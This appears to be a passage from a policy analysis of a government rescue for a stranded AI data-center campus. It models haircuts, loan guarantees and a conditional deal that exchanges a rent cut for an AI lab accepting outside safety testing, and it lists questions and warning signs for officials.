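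The government could also buy the empty campus at a distressed price. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, opposes bailing out AI companies and proposes that Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud. If the government bought the campus for $10 billion and the guarantee failed, the lenders would lose $20 billion. The public would own computers that universities and safety researchers could use, but it would have no more say over the lab's models than before. Ramzanali also argues that any aid to companies should bring the public a benefit in proportion to the aid, such as shares. Covering the debt gap without conditions would not meet that standard.

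#### Three labs failing together

Suppose three labs have identical leases and fail in the same month. The three empty campuses would compete for replacement tenants, so the table uses an assumed rent of $1.5 billion per campus instead of $2.5 billion. Meeting the guarantees would then cost six times as much as in the original case, whereas every cost would only triple if the rent stayed at $2.5 billion. A chipmaker that had guaranteed all three leases would owe $6 billion a year, so it would also be more likely to need help.

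If three labs failed together, the government would have a better chance of influencing AI development. Safety terms would cover all three labs instead of one, and limits on training could start once all three had signed, though one lab's refusal could delay the limits for all of them.

#### A 20% haircut

A 20% haircut would reduce the debt to $24 billion and the yearly payments to $2.8 billion. The lab's $3 billion would cover those payments with $200 million to spare, so the operator wouldn't need public money. If the chipmaker's guarantee shrank along with the debt, meeting it would cost only $300 million a year. If the government bought the debt at its reduced value, it would overpay by about $2.6 billion.

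Topping up the rent would make no sense after a haircut, because all $6 billion would go to the operator's shareholders while its lenders took a loss. Rasmussen and Skeel (2017), who studied the bailouts of the 2008 crisis, argue that a rescue should preserve the existing order of priority among investors.

Whether the lenders would accept a $6 billion haircut depends mostly on how much they expect the chipmaker to pay. GAO's *Guidelines For Rescuing Large Failing Firms And Municipalities* (1984), based on four rescues in the 1970s and early 1980s, warns that creditors won't give up more than they expect to lose in bankruptcy. If the lenders expect the chipmaker to pay nothing, their expected loss is $8.6 billion, so the haircut is a good deal for them. If they expect it to pay half of what it promised, their expected loss falls to $4.3 billion and they will refuse. They will also refuse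 if they think the government will eventually pay them in full.

Even if most lenders were willing, a few could hold out. In 2008, the New York Fed decided to treat all of AIG's major counterparties equally, which in effect gave each of them a veto over haircuts, according to *Sigtarp report criticises New York Fed* (2009). In bankruptcy court, however, a plan can bind the dissenting members of a group of creditors if more than half of those voting accept it and they hold at least two-thirds of the debt owed to those voting.

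A haircut saves public money but gives the government no influence over the lab. The lab still gets its lower rent, and officials have less to offer in return for safety terms because the operator no longer needs their help.

### A rescue that depends on the lab

The government doesn't have to spend $6 billion to get the lab's signature. It could offer the operator the cheaper $1.5 billion rescue on condition that the lab signs safety terms. This is a pass-through condition, and it could work here because the lab wants something from the deal, a rent cut worth $2 billion a year. The agreement would have five parts:

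1. The lab agrees to outside testing before each release, resident evaluators and protection of its weights for five years.
2. The operator lowers the rent to $3 billion a year for three years and pays no dividends during that time.
3. The Treasury pays the operator $125 million a quarter, starting after the lab has signed.
4. The lab owes the government the $6 billion it saves in rent. The government cancels $1.2 billion of this for each of the five years in which the lab keeps its promises, and anything left is due at the end.
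5. The lenders and the chipmaker consent to the new lease. In return for the money, the government gets warrants to buy shares in the operator.

The fourth part puts the penalty for a broken promise on the lab instead of on its landlord's lenders. But a lab that expected to earn $10 billion from a new model might release it without testing and accept the penalty. So the government would also need the right to ask a court to stop a release.

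Congress has attached policy goals to a rescue before. When it aided Chrysler in 1980, it required the company to meet certain energy-efficiency goals, as Dodaro (2008), then acting head of GAO, noted in *Auto Industry*. Dodaro also recommended that a board oversee the aid to carmakers, with access to the companies' records and members from agencies that knew the industry. For this rescue, those agencies would include CAISI.

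GAO's 1984 guidelines suggest that such a board should approve the recipient's most important plans and contracts. It should send a risky plan back to the managers instead of writing its own, because otherwise the government could end up responsible for the outcome. If a model failed a test, the board could likewise say what was wrong and leave the lab to fix it.

GAO recommends warrants because high fees would drain cash from a struggling company. Warrants also give the company a reason to repay quickly. Rasmussen and Skeel likewise want governments to exit as soon as possible. A quick exit makes sense for the money, but the safety terms should last the full five years even if the operator recovers in one. The government would hold warrants in the operator instead of the lab because of Warren's concern about leniency.

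#### Why the companies might agree

Under the rescue, the operator's shareholders would get nothing for three years but keep the chance of receiving $5 billion a year in rent from the fourth year. If the lab left instead, they would get nothing, because the replacement rent and the guarantee together would only just cover the debt.

The chipmaker saves $3 billion over three years if the lab stays, so it could pay the operator's entire $1.5 billion gap and still be $1.5 billion better off. A chipmaker with enough cash might therefore arrange the rent cut privately, without any safety terms. The government should allow this, because a rescue would spend public money protecting a company that can pay what it guaranteed. The combined rescue is useful only when the chipmaker can't pay or has given no guarantee.

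#### When the lab would refuse

Under the rescue, the lab would pay $9 billion in rent over three years. It would sign only if the safety terms cost it less than the rescue would save it compared with its best alternative.

| The lab's best alternative | Cost over three years | The most the safety terms could cost before it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money from investors and pay the full rent | $15 billion | $6 billion |
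| Move to a similar campus at $2.5 billion a year, with $4 billion of moving costs and legal claims | $11.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Make the same move with $1 billion of such costs | $8.5 billion | Nothing, since moving is already cheaper |
| Wait for officials to help the operator without conditions | $9 billion | Nothing |

Suppose testing and evaluators would cost the lab $300 million over three years. The lab would accept them in the first two cases. If the government also wanted the power to delay releases, and the lab expected those delays to cost it $3 billion, the lab would sign only in the first case. Officials who insisted on that power in the second case could lose the testing as well.

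A slump would make the lab more likely to refuse. If rent for a similar campus fell to $1.5 billion a year, even the expensive move would cost only $8.5 billion, so the lab would leave. Officials therefore need to know the current price of computing before they decide what to ask for.

The lab may also doubt that officials would leave the operator without help. If it could otherwise raise the full rent but thought there was a 75% chance that officials would give in, signing would be worth $1.5 billion to it on average, instead of $6 billion. It would then reject the power to delay releases.

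Officials would have a reason to give in, because if the lab left and the chipmaker couldn't pay, protecting the lenders would cost $3 billion over three years instead of $1.5 billion. Congress could make a refusal more believable by barring payments to any operator whose main tenant hadn't signed the safety terms. The government could then offer the $3 billion only if the replacement tenant accepted those terms. But if that tenant wasn't an AI lab, officials would do better to admit they were only protecting the lenders.

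### Questions for a real proposal

The five-question test shows whether a rescue could influence model development. The lease adds some questions about where the money goes and what the companies would do without it:

- What is the rescue for? GAO lists several possible purposes, including keeping a service running, saving jobs and preventing a wider financial collapse, and warns that they can conflict.
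- What happens if the government pays nothing? The answer should include the replacement rent, the operator's reserves and any private guarantee.
- How much of each public dollar would go to lenders, to shareholders and to the lab?
- How much would each of them lose in bankruptcy, and how much of that have they agreed to give up?
- What is the lab's best alternative, and how much would it cost?
- How much does the lab save, and what has it signed in return?
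- If the lab breaks its promises, who pays the penalty?
- Which safety terms continue after the money has been repaid?
- Would the rescue hurt competitors that managed without help? GAO counts this as a cost, and it would be a serious one if the competitor had been more careful about safety.
- How much would the rescue cost if the problem lasted for the rest of the lease?

Officials should get the answers in writing. Rasmussen and Skeel recommend that a government be as open as possible about a rescue and explain clearly why it is acting. A government that publishes its answers makes it easier for others to notice if a rescue announced as AI safety policy only protects creditors. Several signs would suggest this:

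- The payment exactly matches the shortfall on the debt.
- The government pays face value for debt that trades for less.
- The lab appears in the announcement but doesn't sign the contract.
- The lab's rent falls, but its duties stay the same.
- The contract describes the lenders' rights in detail but asks the lab only to make "reasonable efforts" on safety.
- The safety terms end when the lenders have been repaid.
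- The money goes out first, and officials promise to negotiate safety terms later.

The last sign should be enough to stop a payment. Senator Ron Wyden has taken a similar position on AI industry oversight, telling Quartz, "I'm not signing off until we have that in place."
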